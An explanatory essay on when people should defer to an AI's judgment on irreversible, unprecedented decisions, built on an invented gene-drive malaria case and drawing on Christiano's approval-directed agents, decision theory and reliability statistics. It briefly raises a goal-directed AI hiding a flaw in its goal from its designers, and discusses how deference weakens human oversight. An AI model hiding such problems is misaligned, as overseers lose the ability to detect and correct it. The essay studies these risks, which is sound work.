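# Deference to AI judgment in irreversible and unprecedented decisions

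## Which decisions are in dispute, and what is deference to an AI?

A person defers to an AI when she acts on its judgment because it is the AI's, without having reached the same conclusion herself. If she checks the AI's argument and comes to agree with it, she is not deferring. Drivers defer to navigation software when they take a turn it suggests that they would not have chosen. The usual justification for deferring is the AI's track record, meaning its past judgments whose outcomes somebody later checked. If nearly all of those judgments were right, the AI is probably right this time too.

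That reasoning is weakest for decisions that are irreversible and unlike anything in the record. Critics of deference argue that even an excellent record gives little guidance for such decisions, because it comes from different kinds of cases. Defenders reply that someone still has to decide, and that a person who doesn't defer may decide worse than the AI would.

### Approval-directed agents

The problem is easiest to see in a proposal from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the proposal in *Approval directed agents*, published on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and alignment. He imagines an AI agent, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest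 expected rating.

Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever actions lead to its goal. If the designers get the goal slightly wrong, such an agent has a motive to hide the problem. By contrast, if Hugh rates actions lazily, Arthur just behaves lazily too, and Christiano expects people would soon notice.

Christiano concedes that this procedure limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. No other procedure produces actions that Hugh would rate more highly, but the actions Hugh rates highest may not be the best ones. In chess, for example, if Arthur calculates that a queen sacrifice wins twenty moves later, but Hugh after all his thinking would still see only a lost queen, Arthur does not play it. Christiano writes that "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability" bounds the quality of the decision, since an action has to look good to both.

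Several features of the proposal raise Hugh's side of that minimum. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate a decision instead of asking him, so the imagined Hugh can think for far longer than the real one could, examine the decision in very fine detail, and use assistants, powerful computers or even hindsight. Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to set up a more capable overseer. Of these features, hindsight seems to matter most here. A Hugh who knew how the game ended would rate the queen sacrifice highly, and if Arthur predicted that rating correctly, it would play the move. But during the game, the real Hugh has only Arthur's prediction of what his better-informed self would say.

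How Hugh rates actions also matters when one of the outcomes is a disaster. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives, however bad a collapse would be. Christiano suggests that Hugh instead give a very bad rating to a mistaken crossing and only a small penalty to excessive caution. With an illustrative rating of −1,000 for a collapse, the expected rating of driving falls to 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and Arthur stays put. Hugh can rate this way only if he has some idea of how bad the outcomes are, as he does for a bridge.

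### Deference and the track record

Deference would be another way past Christiano's limit. Hugh can approve an action he is unable to assess because Arthur has been right before. For example, he can approve the queen sacrifice without seeing why it wins, because he has watched Arthur win many games with moves he did not understand. Once Hugh rates actions this way, his own skill at chess no longer limits Arthur, and he benefits from moves he would otherwise have vetoed.

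Hugh also loses a check, because his rating is no longer a test of the action separate from Arthur's. He now approves what Arthur recommends, and Arthur recommends what it expects him to approve. Only Arthur's own estimate ties this circle to the merits of the action, and Hugh's only reason to trust that estimate is the record. If the record is a poor guide to the decision at hand, Hugh has no other check left.

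Philosophers have long debated whether laypeople should replace their own judgment with that of human experts, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the debate to AI. According to the track-record argument, as he presents it, if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because any compromise between the two mixes in the less reliable judgment and lowers your accuracy. Lange calls this view AI preemptionism and rejects it, partly because an AI's statistical success may lead users to assume wrongly that it has already taken account of everything they know.

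He prefers what he calls a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is one weighty reason among the user's others. In practice this still involves a good deal of deference. A user should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, and should withhold or revisit that deference in any of these circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
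- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has a reason of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

When an overseer faces something wholly new, the two views differ less than they seem to. She has few reasons of her own to weigh against the AI's output, so adding the output to those reasons has nearly the same effect as replacing them with it. The views differ mostly in the condition about validated domains, under which she should defer only within the domains people have tested. Much of the dispute is about where those domains end and whether anything could justify deferring beyond them.

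Lange writes about belief, which a person can suspend for as long as she likes. An overseer's position is harder because she has to decide what to do, and leaving things as they are has consequences too. Her problem is still smaller than that of a handoff, in which people give AI systems standing authority over a wide range of decisions. She has a single piece of advice, which she can accept or reject.

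### Irreversible, unprecedented and one-shot decisions

A decision is irreversible when nobody can undo its important effects at an acceptable cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that irreversibility may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and that the useful question is how much reversal would cost. People can restore many lost forests with enough money and time, but they cannot bring back those killed by air pollution.

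Sunstein suggests that when people call something irreversible, they usually mean a large and lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but the loss is too small to need a policy. In the literal sense, every act is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working can't get that afternoon back, and a government that tears up a highway can't recover the years when the land could have been used for something else.

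Calling an action reversible involves a judgment about which of its effects matter. Suppose a government floods a valley for a reservoir and drains it thirty years later. A farmer who has his fields back may say the harm is undone, while a neighbour whose family graves lay under the water may say it is not. They can agree about every physical fact and still disagree about whether the harm was undone. An AI instructed to act freely on reversible matters and ask about the rest would therefore need some account of what people value to tell which matters are reversible.

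A decision is unprecedented when no past case resembles it in the respects that determine the right answer. This too comes in degrees and depends on how the decision is described. Almost any decision has precedents if it is described loosely, but adding enough detail will rule them all out. "Releasing insects to control a pest" has decades of precedent, since governments have released sterile insects by the billion. But those releases were safe in large part because sterile insects die without offspring, so they are a poor precedent for releasing insects whose modification spreads by breeding.

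A one-shot decision is one that the decider can make only once, so the result cannot improve a second attempt. An irreversible decision need not be one-shot. Removing a kidney is irreversible, but surgeons have removed many kidneys and learned from each operation. Unlike one-shot decisions, irreversible decisions can build up a good record if there are many of them and they fail separately. Here too there are intermediate cases. A trial on a remote island, for example, can inform a later decision about the mainland, to the extent that the two places are alike.

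Real decisions fall into all four combinations of reversibility and precedent.

| | Many similar cases | Few or no similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Largely reversible** | Extending seasonal malaria chemoprevention to another district | Putting the first malaria vaccine into a routine immunisation programme |
| **Largely irreversible** | Felling another stand of old-growth redwoods in California | Releasing the myxoma virus among Australia's wild rabbits in 1950 |

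Seasonal chemoprevention means giving children preventive drugs during the months when malaria spreads most. It reached 54 million children in 20 countries in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). A health ministry that adds a district therefore has plenty of experience to draw on and can stop after a season. The malaria vaccine was new when the first programme adopted it, but a ministry could halt that programme too, though it could not take back the doses already given. Loggers who cut the redwoods could see from cleared land nearby what would follow, but a thousand-year-old tree would take at least a thousand years to replace.

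The scientists who released the myxoma virus to reduce rabbit numbers had no earlier release to learn from, apart from some small trials in which the virus had died out. Within months it had spread across much of south-eastern Australia, and nobody could have undone the release.

The dispute over deference concerns decisions that are both irreversible and unprecedented, such as whether to release a new virus. An overseer who takes an AI's advice on that decision could not undo a release, and she has no similar cases against which to check the AI's judgment. With a new vaccine programme, she can watch what happens and change course. In forestry, she can compare the AI's earlier advice with what happened to earlier stands of trees.

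### The gene-drive case

Suppose an AI has advised the head of a malaria programme in a badly affected country on 1,000 reversible decisions over several years, such as where to send bed nets and which insecticide to buy. She checked how each one turned out. The AI was right in 970 cases and wrong in 30, and she corrected the 30 mistakes. It now advises her to release a self-spreading gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The case is imaginary, including the AI's record and the probabilities.

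A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to nearly all of a carrier's offspring, rather than to about half, as an ordinary gene does. It can therefore spread through a wild population from a small release, even if it harms the insects that carry it. The drive in this case would reduce the number of mosquitoes.

The drive is attractive because it spreads with each generation without further human decisions, but this also makes it hard to undo. Once the modified mosquitoes have bred with wild ones, nobody can find and remove all the carriers, and mosquitoes cross borders. If the mosquito population collapsed and this harmed other species or made room for a worse insect, switching off the drive would not by itself restore what was there before.

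Geneticists have proposed partial remedies. One is to release a second drive to overwrite the first. That might cancel the original trait, but it would leave engineered DNA in the population, and the second drive would itself spread. Other drives are designed with limits. Some would stop spreading after a number of generations. Others would spread only while carriers exceed a certain share of the population, so people could eliminate them by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes. These limits make a drive easier to reverse, but they also mean it covers less ground or needs much larger releases. The overseer's AI recommends a drive without such limits, so her decision is near, but not quite at, the irreversible end of Sunstein's continuum.

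It is also close to unprecedented. In April 2026, WHO still counted the genetic modification of mosquitoes, a broader category than gene drives, among technologies in development, according to *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000*, a report by the Nigerian investigative news outlet The ICIR. More time to think would probably not help the overseer much, because she lacks observations of how a wild mosquito population and the animals around it respond to a drive.

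The case for acting is still strong. WHO estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, the latest year with a published count, or about 1,670 people a day. About 95% of the deaths were in its African region, mostly among children under five. Existing tools save many lives, and WHO credits wider use of the newer ones with preventing about a million deaths that year. But mosquitoes in 48 countries now have confirmed resistance to pyrethroids, the insecticides on most bed nets, and resistance to antimalarial drugs is also growing.

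If the AI's record carried over fully to this decision, its advice would have a 3% chance of being wrong, and the overseer couldn't correct the mistake as she corrected the other 30. If she refuses and the advice was right, people will die of malaria in the meantime, which is also irreversible.

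## Why might a good track record say little about an unprecedented decision?

The objection to deferring to the AI on the gene drive combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the AI's record is not good evidence about the new case. Its 970 successes involved matters such as bed nets and insecticides, and skill at those choices may have little to do with predicting how an ecosystem responds to an engineered gene. The second is that nobody could correct the AI's mistake in time. When the AI recommended the wrong insecticide, the overseer saw mosquitoes survive it and switched products, but if the drive is a mistake, she will find out only after it has spread.

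The strongest form of the objection is that the AI's record gives her no reason to follow this advice, even if the AI has been excellent at everything it has done so far. When people are unsure whether a good record applies to a new kind of problem, they usually try the advice and see what happens, but she can't do that safely here.

### Which past cases count?

To infer anything from a track record, the overseer has to choose a reference class, meaning the set of past cases over which she calculates a success rate. The advice to release the drive belongs to many such sets at once, and the AI's success rate may differ between them. Suppose its imaginary record breaks down like this:

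| Past cases counted | AI was right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All checked decisions | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
| Decisions that turned on how wild insects would react to a new measure | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Releases of larva-eating fish into water tanks | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Releases of organisms that spread by themselves | none | no rate |

Every row describes the same AI, and the gene drive resembles each row in some way. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. The problem is usually raised against frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies. Hájek argues that it also affects the main rival accounts, including subjectivism, which defines a probability as somebody's degree of belief. So the overseer still faces the problem if she calls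 the 97% her personal confidence in the AI, because she has to decide which features of the case her confidence should depend on.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the table, that is probably the second row, so she would expect the AI to be right 80% of the time. But the rule stops at that row because narrower classes lack reliable statistics. The remaining differences may still matter, and whether an organism spreads by itself could matter more than anything else in the table.

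The problem is milder for someone who makes a great many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can then minimize it, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. This is reassuring about the AI's routine advice, which comes in large numbers, but not about the gene drive, which is an individual case.

### Decisions by similarity

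The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, made the similarity of past cases the basis of a formal theory of choice. In their theory a case has three parts: a problem q, the act a that somebody chose, and the result r. A person who faces a new problem p gives each available act a score,

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

where the sum runs over the cases she knows of in which somebody chose that act. The term s(p, q) is the similarity between the old problem and the new one, from 0 to 1. The term u(r) measures how good the result was, and is positive for results she would like to repeat and negative for results she would rather avoid. She then chooses the act with the highest score.

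The book *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* includes the example of President Clinton's decision about military intervention in Bosnia. Supporters cited the Gulf War as a similar case that went well, and opponents cited Vietnam. Two people can agree about everything that happened in both wars and still disagree about Bosnia because they judge the similarities differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both people count the Gulf War as +10 and Vietnam as −20. If one of them rates Bosnia's similarity to the Gulf War at 0.6 and to Vietnam at 0.2, sending troops scores 6 − 4 = 2. If the other swaps the two similarities, it scores 2 − 12 = −10.

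If no past case is at all similar, every term in the sum is zero, and so is the score. An act that nobody has tried also scores zero. If all the available acts score zero, the theory leaves the choice arbitrary.

Oddly, this means that nothing about the gene drive itself affects the overseer's choice. She has years of results from bed nets and drugs, so continuing with them has its own score. Zero on the scale marks what Gilboa and Schmeidler call the aspiration level, the result that would just satisfy her. The drive has no history, so it scores zero. If she is satisfied with the existing programme, it scores above zero and she keeps it. If she finds the remaining deaths unacceptable, the programme scores below zero and she chooses the drive.

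She could instead describe her option as "following the AI's advice", an act with 1,000 past cases. Suppose each of the 970 successes counts as +1 and each of the 30 mistakes as −1. Even if every past case has a similarity of only 0.01 to the gene drive, the score is 0.01 × (970 − 30) = 9.4. This apparently strong support comes mostly from repetition. Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge that their sum can favour an act simply because people have chosen it often, and that it may produce habits. They also consider an average weighted by similarity, which removes the reward for repetition. But if all the past cases are equally remote, the low similarity cancels out, and the AI looks as good as it would if they were all close.

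Later versions of case-based decision theory let an overseer use more than each act's own record. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, included experience with similar acts, so that releasing sterile insects could count a little towards releasing a gene drive. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, combined past cases with theories about how the data arise. An overseer with no similar case might still have a good theory of how genes spread, but she would then be relying on that theory rather than on the AI's record.

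### The transfer probability

Neither the sum nor the average captures the natural thought that remote evidence should leave the overseer less sure. A simpler formula does. Let w, the transfer probability, be the probability that whatever made the AI right in past cases also holds in the new one. If it holds, the AI has its usual 97% chance of being right. If it does not, assume that the AI is no better than a coin toss between releasing the drive and holding back. Then

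accuracy = 0.97w + 0.5(1 − w).

At w = 1, the record carries over fully and the advice is 97% accurate. Accuracy falls to about 80% at w = 0.64 and to 50% at w = 0. An overseer who puts w at 0.64 should therefore expect about a 20% chance that the advice is wrong, more than six times the 3% error rate in the record. To be 90% sure of the advice, she would need w to be at least 0.85.

A better record would not help her much. If the AI had been right in 999 of the 1,000 cases, its accuracy at w = 0.64 would rise only from 0.80 to 0.82. With the original record, increasing w to 0.84 would raise its accuracy to 0.89. She would learn very little about w from another thousand successes with bed nets, which would mostly confirm a number she already knows.

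The formula treats the AI's skill as carrying over completely or not at all, but its grasp of genetics might carry over while its sense of how mosquitoes respond to spraying does not. The floor of 0.5 is also an assumption, and it may be too high. Trying something new is often the right advice when a decision is reversible, because people can stop if it fails. An AI that learned this from reversible decisions would lean towards releasing the drive, even though people couldn't undo the release. With a floor of 0.3, accuracy at w = 0.64 falls to about 0.73.

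### Rare disasters

Even if w is 1, so that the record carries over perfectly, it is weak evidence about rare disasters. None of the AI's 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions was catastrophic, which might reassure the overseer. If every decision carries the same independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of getting through n decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

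For 1,000 decisions the bound is 0.3%, or about one in 333. The true probability may be far lower, but the record can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, she would need about three million decisions without a catastrophe. If the first thousand took five years, three million would take 15,000 years at the same rate.

Engineers met the same difficulty with safety-critical software. Civil airliners were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a program met this requirement. In their analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion failure-free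 hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

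Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the argument that a new product deserves trust because similar products worked, which is close to the overseer's argument about the AI. They found that it could fail because the past products are only a sample, so their success rate is uncertain, or because the new product may not belong to the same population. For software, they found no convincing measure of similarity that would settle whether it does. For example, they could not say how much a system that lands an aircraft automatically has in common with one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically.

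They used a standard formula for the sampling error alone. For someone who starts with no opinion and then sees n successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. With no trials, it is one half, which is also the floor in the transfer formula.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still recognised that testing could hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But a system can be very reliable without anyone being able to prove it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. So a lack of proof is not evidence that an AI is dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini also discuss designing a system's surroundings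 so that no one has to rely on such extreme reliability. For instance, British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

For a single decision, a bound of 0.3% is small compared with the 20% chance of error that the overseer faces at w = 0.64. She might also accept a 0.3% risk of disaster to prevent many deaths from malaria. But the risk grows if she defers repeatedly. Over a hundred decisions, a 0.3% chance of catastrophe in each becomes a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe.

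The bound is also too favorable to the AI, because it treats all 1,000 decisions as ones that could have caused a catastrophe. They were reversible decisions about things like nets and insecticides, and hardly any of them could have. Almost none of them tested the AI's ability to avoid an irreversible disaster.

### Mistakes that come too late to correct

The second claim concerns what happens after an error. Christiano has described a "low-stakes" setting, in which no single decision or handful of decisions matters much. Only the AI's average performance counts, measured over a period much longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the AI may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases lets it adapt before the losses add up to much.

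In that setting, an AI doesn't need to be right about unfamiliar cases in advance, which is why a low w is tolerable for reversible decisions. If the AI moves from bed nets to vaccine deliveries and its skill does not carry over, the overseer finds out after losing a few deliveries.

Christiano's formal version of the goal is that the AI's total performance should fall short of a well-aligned AI's by no more than

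O(ρk√T).

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can matter. It is an upper limit on the difference in expected value between two outputs the AI could give at one step, assuming that it behaves well afterwards.
- k is the delay before the AI can learn from a decision, so data gathered up to step t can shape its behaviour from step t + k onwards.
- The O means "at most some constant times", where the constant does not depend on the other three.

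The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. The bound on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the bound on the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. Suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the total shortfall is at most 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

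If one of the 10,000 decisions is the gene drive, and a wrong choice there would cause a loss of a million units, ρ rises from 1 to 1,000,000 because it has to cover the largest decision. The bound then rises to a billion. But the total loss cannot exceed about 1.01 million units: a million from the drive and at most one from each of the other decisions. Any AI, however bad, would stay within the billion-unit bound, so the bound guarantees nothing.

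The overseer could count the drive separately from the other 9,999 decisions. The bound of 1,000 would still hold for those, but her only bound for the drive would be the full million. Making more decisions would not lower that bound, because she decides on the drive only once.

Even for low-stakes decisions, Christiano offers reasons to expect the bound to roughly hold for neural networks, but no proof. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler learning problems, in which the loss is convex (roughly, it has a single valley for training to descend into). Christiano also points out that low-stakes decisions can add up to harm. If people cannot understand what an AI is doing, their situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which matters much alone.

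The AI achieved its 97% success rate while the overseer was checking results, so part of its success may come from her corrections, and with the drive it gets no corrections along the way. If its developers retrained it after some of the 30 mistakes, many of the 970 successes came from earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair.

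Other countries would learn a great deal from a failed release, and developers could use the results to improve the next AI, so the claim is too strong if it means that nobody could learn from the failure. But the lessons would come too late for the place where the drive had already spread, and perhaps for its neighbours.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have studied a similar question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often very good. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, and largely agreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for skilled intuition:

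- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably connected with what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Burning buildings probably meet the first condition, since they are likely to show early signs of collapse, and an experienced commander has seen enough fires to meet the second. Stock prices fail the first condition because, if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

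For the gene drive, the second condition clearly fails. Neither the AI nor anyone else has had the chance to learn from watching self-spreading drives move through wild mosquito populations. The first condition may hold in part, because inheritance follows regular patterns, but it may be much harder to predict how other species would respond to a collapse in mosquito numbers. Kahneman and Klein describe a closely similar case, in which firefighters were in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding. Steel responds to heat in regular ways, so valid cues may well have existed, but the firefighters had never had the chance to learn them.

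An AI could reasonably practise on simulations, since Klein's commanders also drew on fires they had only imagined or discussed. But the feedback in a simulation comes from a model that somebody wrote. If that model leaves out a species that matters, the AI won't learn about it from the simulation, however often it practises.

Skill in one task is also a poor guide to skill in a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed and bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst may feel equally sure of both judgments, because people's confidence does not reliably track their accuracy. If the same were true of the AI, its claim to be 97% sure about the drive would add little evidence beyond its record.

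Poor feedback can even make a record look better than it is. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He tested them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true. The overseer's checks could also mislead her. If malaria falls at the end of every rainy season, insecticides she sprayed shortly before will look effective even if they did nothing.

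They apply similar standards to algorithms, which they think people should use only when there is a body of similar cases and conditions are unlikely to change. They have in mind fairly simple formulas that predict things like loan defaults. An AI that reasons from published research on mosquito ecology works differently, and the overseer might have other grounds for trusting its reasoning. Their conditions still count against treating its success with insecticides as a reason to trust it here.

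### Is any decision wholly without precedent?

Defenders of deference can reasonably reply that no decision is wholly without precedent, so w is rarely zero. People have released sterile insects and introduced predators to control pests, and ecologists have watched many species invade new territory. Some natural genes also pass to more than half of a carrier's offspring, so the basic mechanism is not new. The AI may also have general abilities that its record does test, such as weighing conflicting studies and noticing when data are limited. These would help with almost any decision.

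A further reply is that every decision, including the next one about bed nets, differs in some respect from all earlier ones. If any difference made a record worthless, nobody could learn from experience. So the critic has to say which differences matter and how much.

This refutes the claim that the record gives no guidance. But it does not show that w is high, and the overseer needs a fairly high w before she can rely on the advice. The AI's accuracy is 0.64 if w is 0.3, and 0.92 if w is 0.9. A record of 970 successes in 1,000 cases is compatible with both, because it does not determine w. Gilboa and Schmeidler similarly treat their similarity function as subjective and expect it to differ between people, though they allow that data may suggest an agreed measure in some applications.

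Somebody therefore has to estimate w. To do it herself, the overseer would need to know which features of a gene drive determine whether releasing it is wise, and she is consulting the AI partly because she doesn't know. The AI might well know more than she does, but if it made the estimate, her trust in its advice would rest on another of its judgments about the same unfamiliar case. Outside experts could do it if they understood both gene drives and the AI, but they have not seen a release either.

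The most promising evidence would be a record of how well the AI had handled new kinds of work before. Suppose it had moved into ten new areas, such as vaccine deliveries or drug resistance, and its accuracy had held up from the start in eight of them. That suggests a transfer probability of about 0.8 for such moves. But all ten were between reversible decisions, and the step to a gene drive may be larger. If the overseer gives a probability of 0.8 that this step is like the earlier ones, and assumes that otherwise nothing carries over, then w is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the AI's accuracy is about 0.80. The ten moves are evidence for the transfer probability, but the overseer guessed the probability that this step is like them. A critic who guessed 0.3 instead would get a w of 0.24 and an accuracy of 0.61 from the same record.

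## What evidence can take the place of a track record?

If the overseer can only guess at w, she can look instead for evidence about this particular piece of advice. She could break it into claims and check them separately, read the AI's argument, or ask other people and other AI systems. She could also test the AI on unfamiliar work whose results somebody already knows, and she would learn more about w from that than from another season of bed nets. She can do all of this before anyone releases a drive.

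### Checking the advice piece by piece

The advice to release the drive rests on many smaller claims, some of which are easy to check.

| Claim behind the advice | What she can do before a release |
|---|---|
| Nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit the drive | Breed carriers with wild mosquitoes in cages and count |
| The mosquitoes will not quickly become resistant to the drive | Watch large caged populations for many generations |
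| Released mosquitoes will find and mate with wild ones | Release marked sterile males and see where they go |
| Fewer of these mosquitoes means less malaria | Compare districts where spraying has reduced their numbers |
| No other species depends heavily on them | Study what local predators eat, which answers part of the question |
| No worse insect will take their place | Very little until their numbers fall |

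The AI's record counts for more once she has split up its advice, because a claim about spraying and malaria resembles decisions the AI has already got right. A laboratory can also repeat a cage experiment as often as she likes, but the experiment can miss rare mutations. If one wild mosquito in ten million has a mutation that blocks the drive, a cage of a few thousand will almost certainly contain no such mosquito, even though a wild population may contain many.

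The decision was unprecedented in large part because of the last two claims, and separating them from the others doesn't make them easier to check. Suppose she is 99% sure of each of the first four claims and 85% sure of each of the last two. If the claims are independent and the advice needs all six, the chance that it is right is 0.99⁴ × 0.85², or about 69%. Even if cage experiments and field studies made her certain of the first four, the chance would rise only to 72%. The true figure may be higher, since the advice could still be right if one of the claims were false. For example, a few predators might suffer, but not enough to outweigh the lives saved.

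She also has to worry about claims missing from the list. A local entomologist might point out that the drive could cross into a related species, which none of the six claims covers. If the AI wrote the list, she is again relying on the AI when she assumes the list is complete.

Splitting an argument into smaller steps makes each one easier to check, but it also adds steps that could be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from physics. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, might produce a hypothetical substance called strange matter, which would convert the whole planet into strange matter. An influential safety analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the chance was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an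 error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

### Arguments with no record behind them

There had never been a nuclear explosion before July 1945, so nobody had a record to consult. Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which could ignite the neighbouring air and spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the opinion that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. The physicists tested the bomb after their calculations satisfied them that the air would not ignite. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the argument in a Los Alamos report the following year.

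A reaction can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons radiate energy, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three scientists chose the most dangerous plausible values. They assumed that nuclei would react practically whenever they touched and that all the energy released would stay close by. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

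The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures. But according to the passage that Inside Science reproduces, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce those temperatures, and collisions between light and electrons would drain still more energy from such a large fireball. The scientists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also admitted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they recommended further work.

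An argument like this can justify great confidence without a track record. This one used well-tested physics, other physicists could check it, and its assumptions overstated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain. Some claims about the gene drive can be supported in the same way. A carrier can at most pass the drive to all of its offspring, so if carriers have no survival advantage and mate at random, their share of the population can at most double each generation. Starting from one mosquito in 1,000, the drive would need about ten generations to reach half the population.

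Worst-case reasoning does not work for the ecological claims, because the worst case for a food web is collapse, and an argument that starts from a collapse cannot rule one out.

Eight years after the report, Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. Its designers expected between 4 and 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

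Someone checking the Bravo calculation line by line could have found every line correct, because the error was an omission. The atmosphere argument had some protection against mistakes of this kind, since a large error in one quantity would have had to exceed a deliberately generous margin to change the conclusion. The Bravo designers were predicting what would happen, so an omission directly affected their prediction. The overseer should therefore ask whether the AI's argument, like the Bravo calculation, is a best estimate that depends on the model being complete. The argument about effects on other species almost certainly is.

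### The chance that an argument is flawed

An argument may contain a mistake even if nobody has found one. Ord and colleagues express the consequence in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

- P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the only figure that the argument itself supplies.
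- P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed.
- P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed.

The formula has the same form as the transfer formula, but it uses the chance that an argument is sound instead of the chance that a skill carries over. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The reader thinks the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

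A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Researchers who studied retractions in biomedical journals estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws is probably higher. The accelerator on Long Island ran for five years before two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, noticed a flaw in its safety report. The report had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

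Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it when the claimed risk is moderate, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower. The correction also matters much less for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

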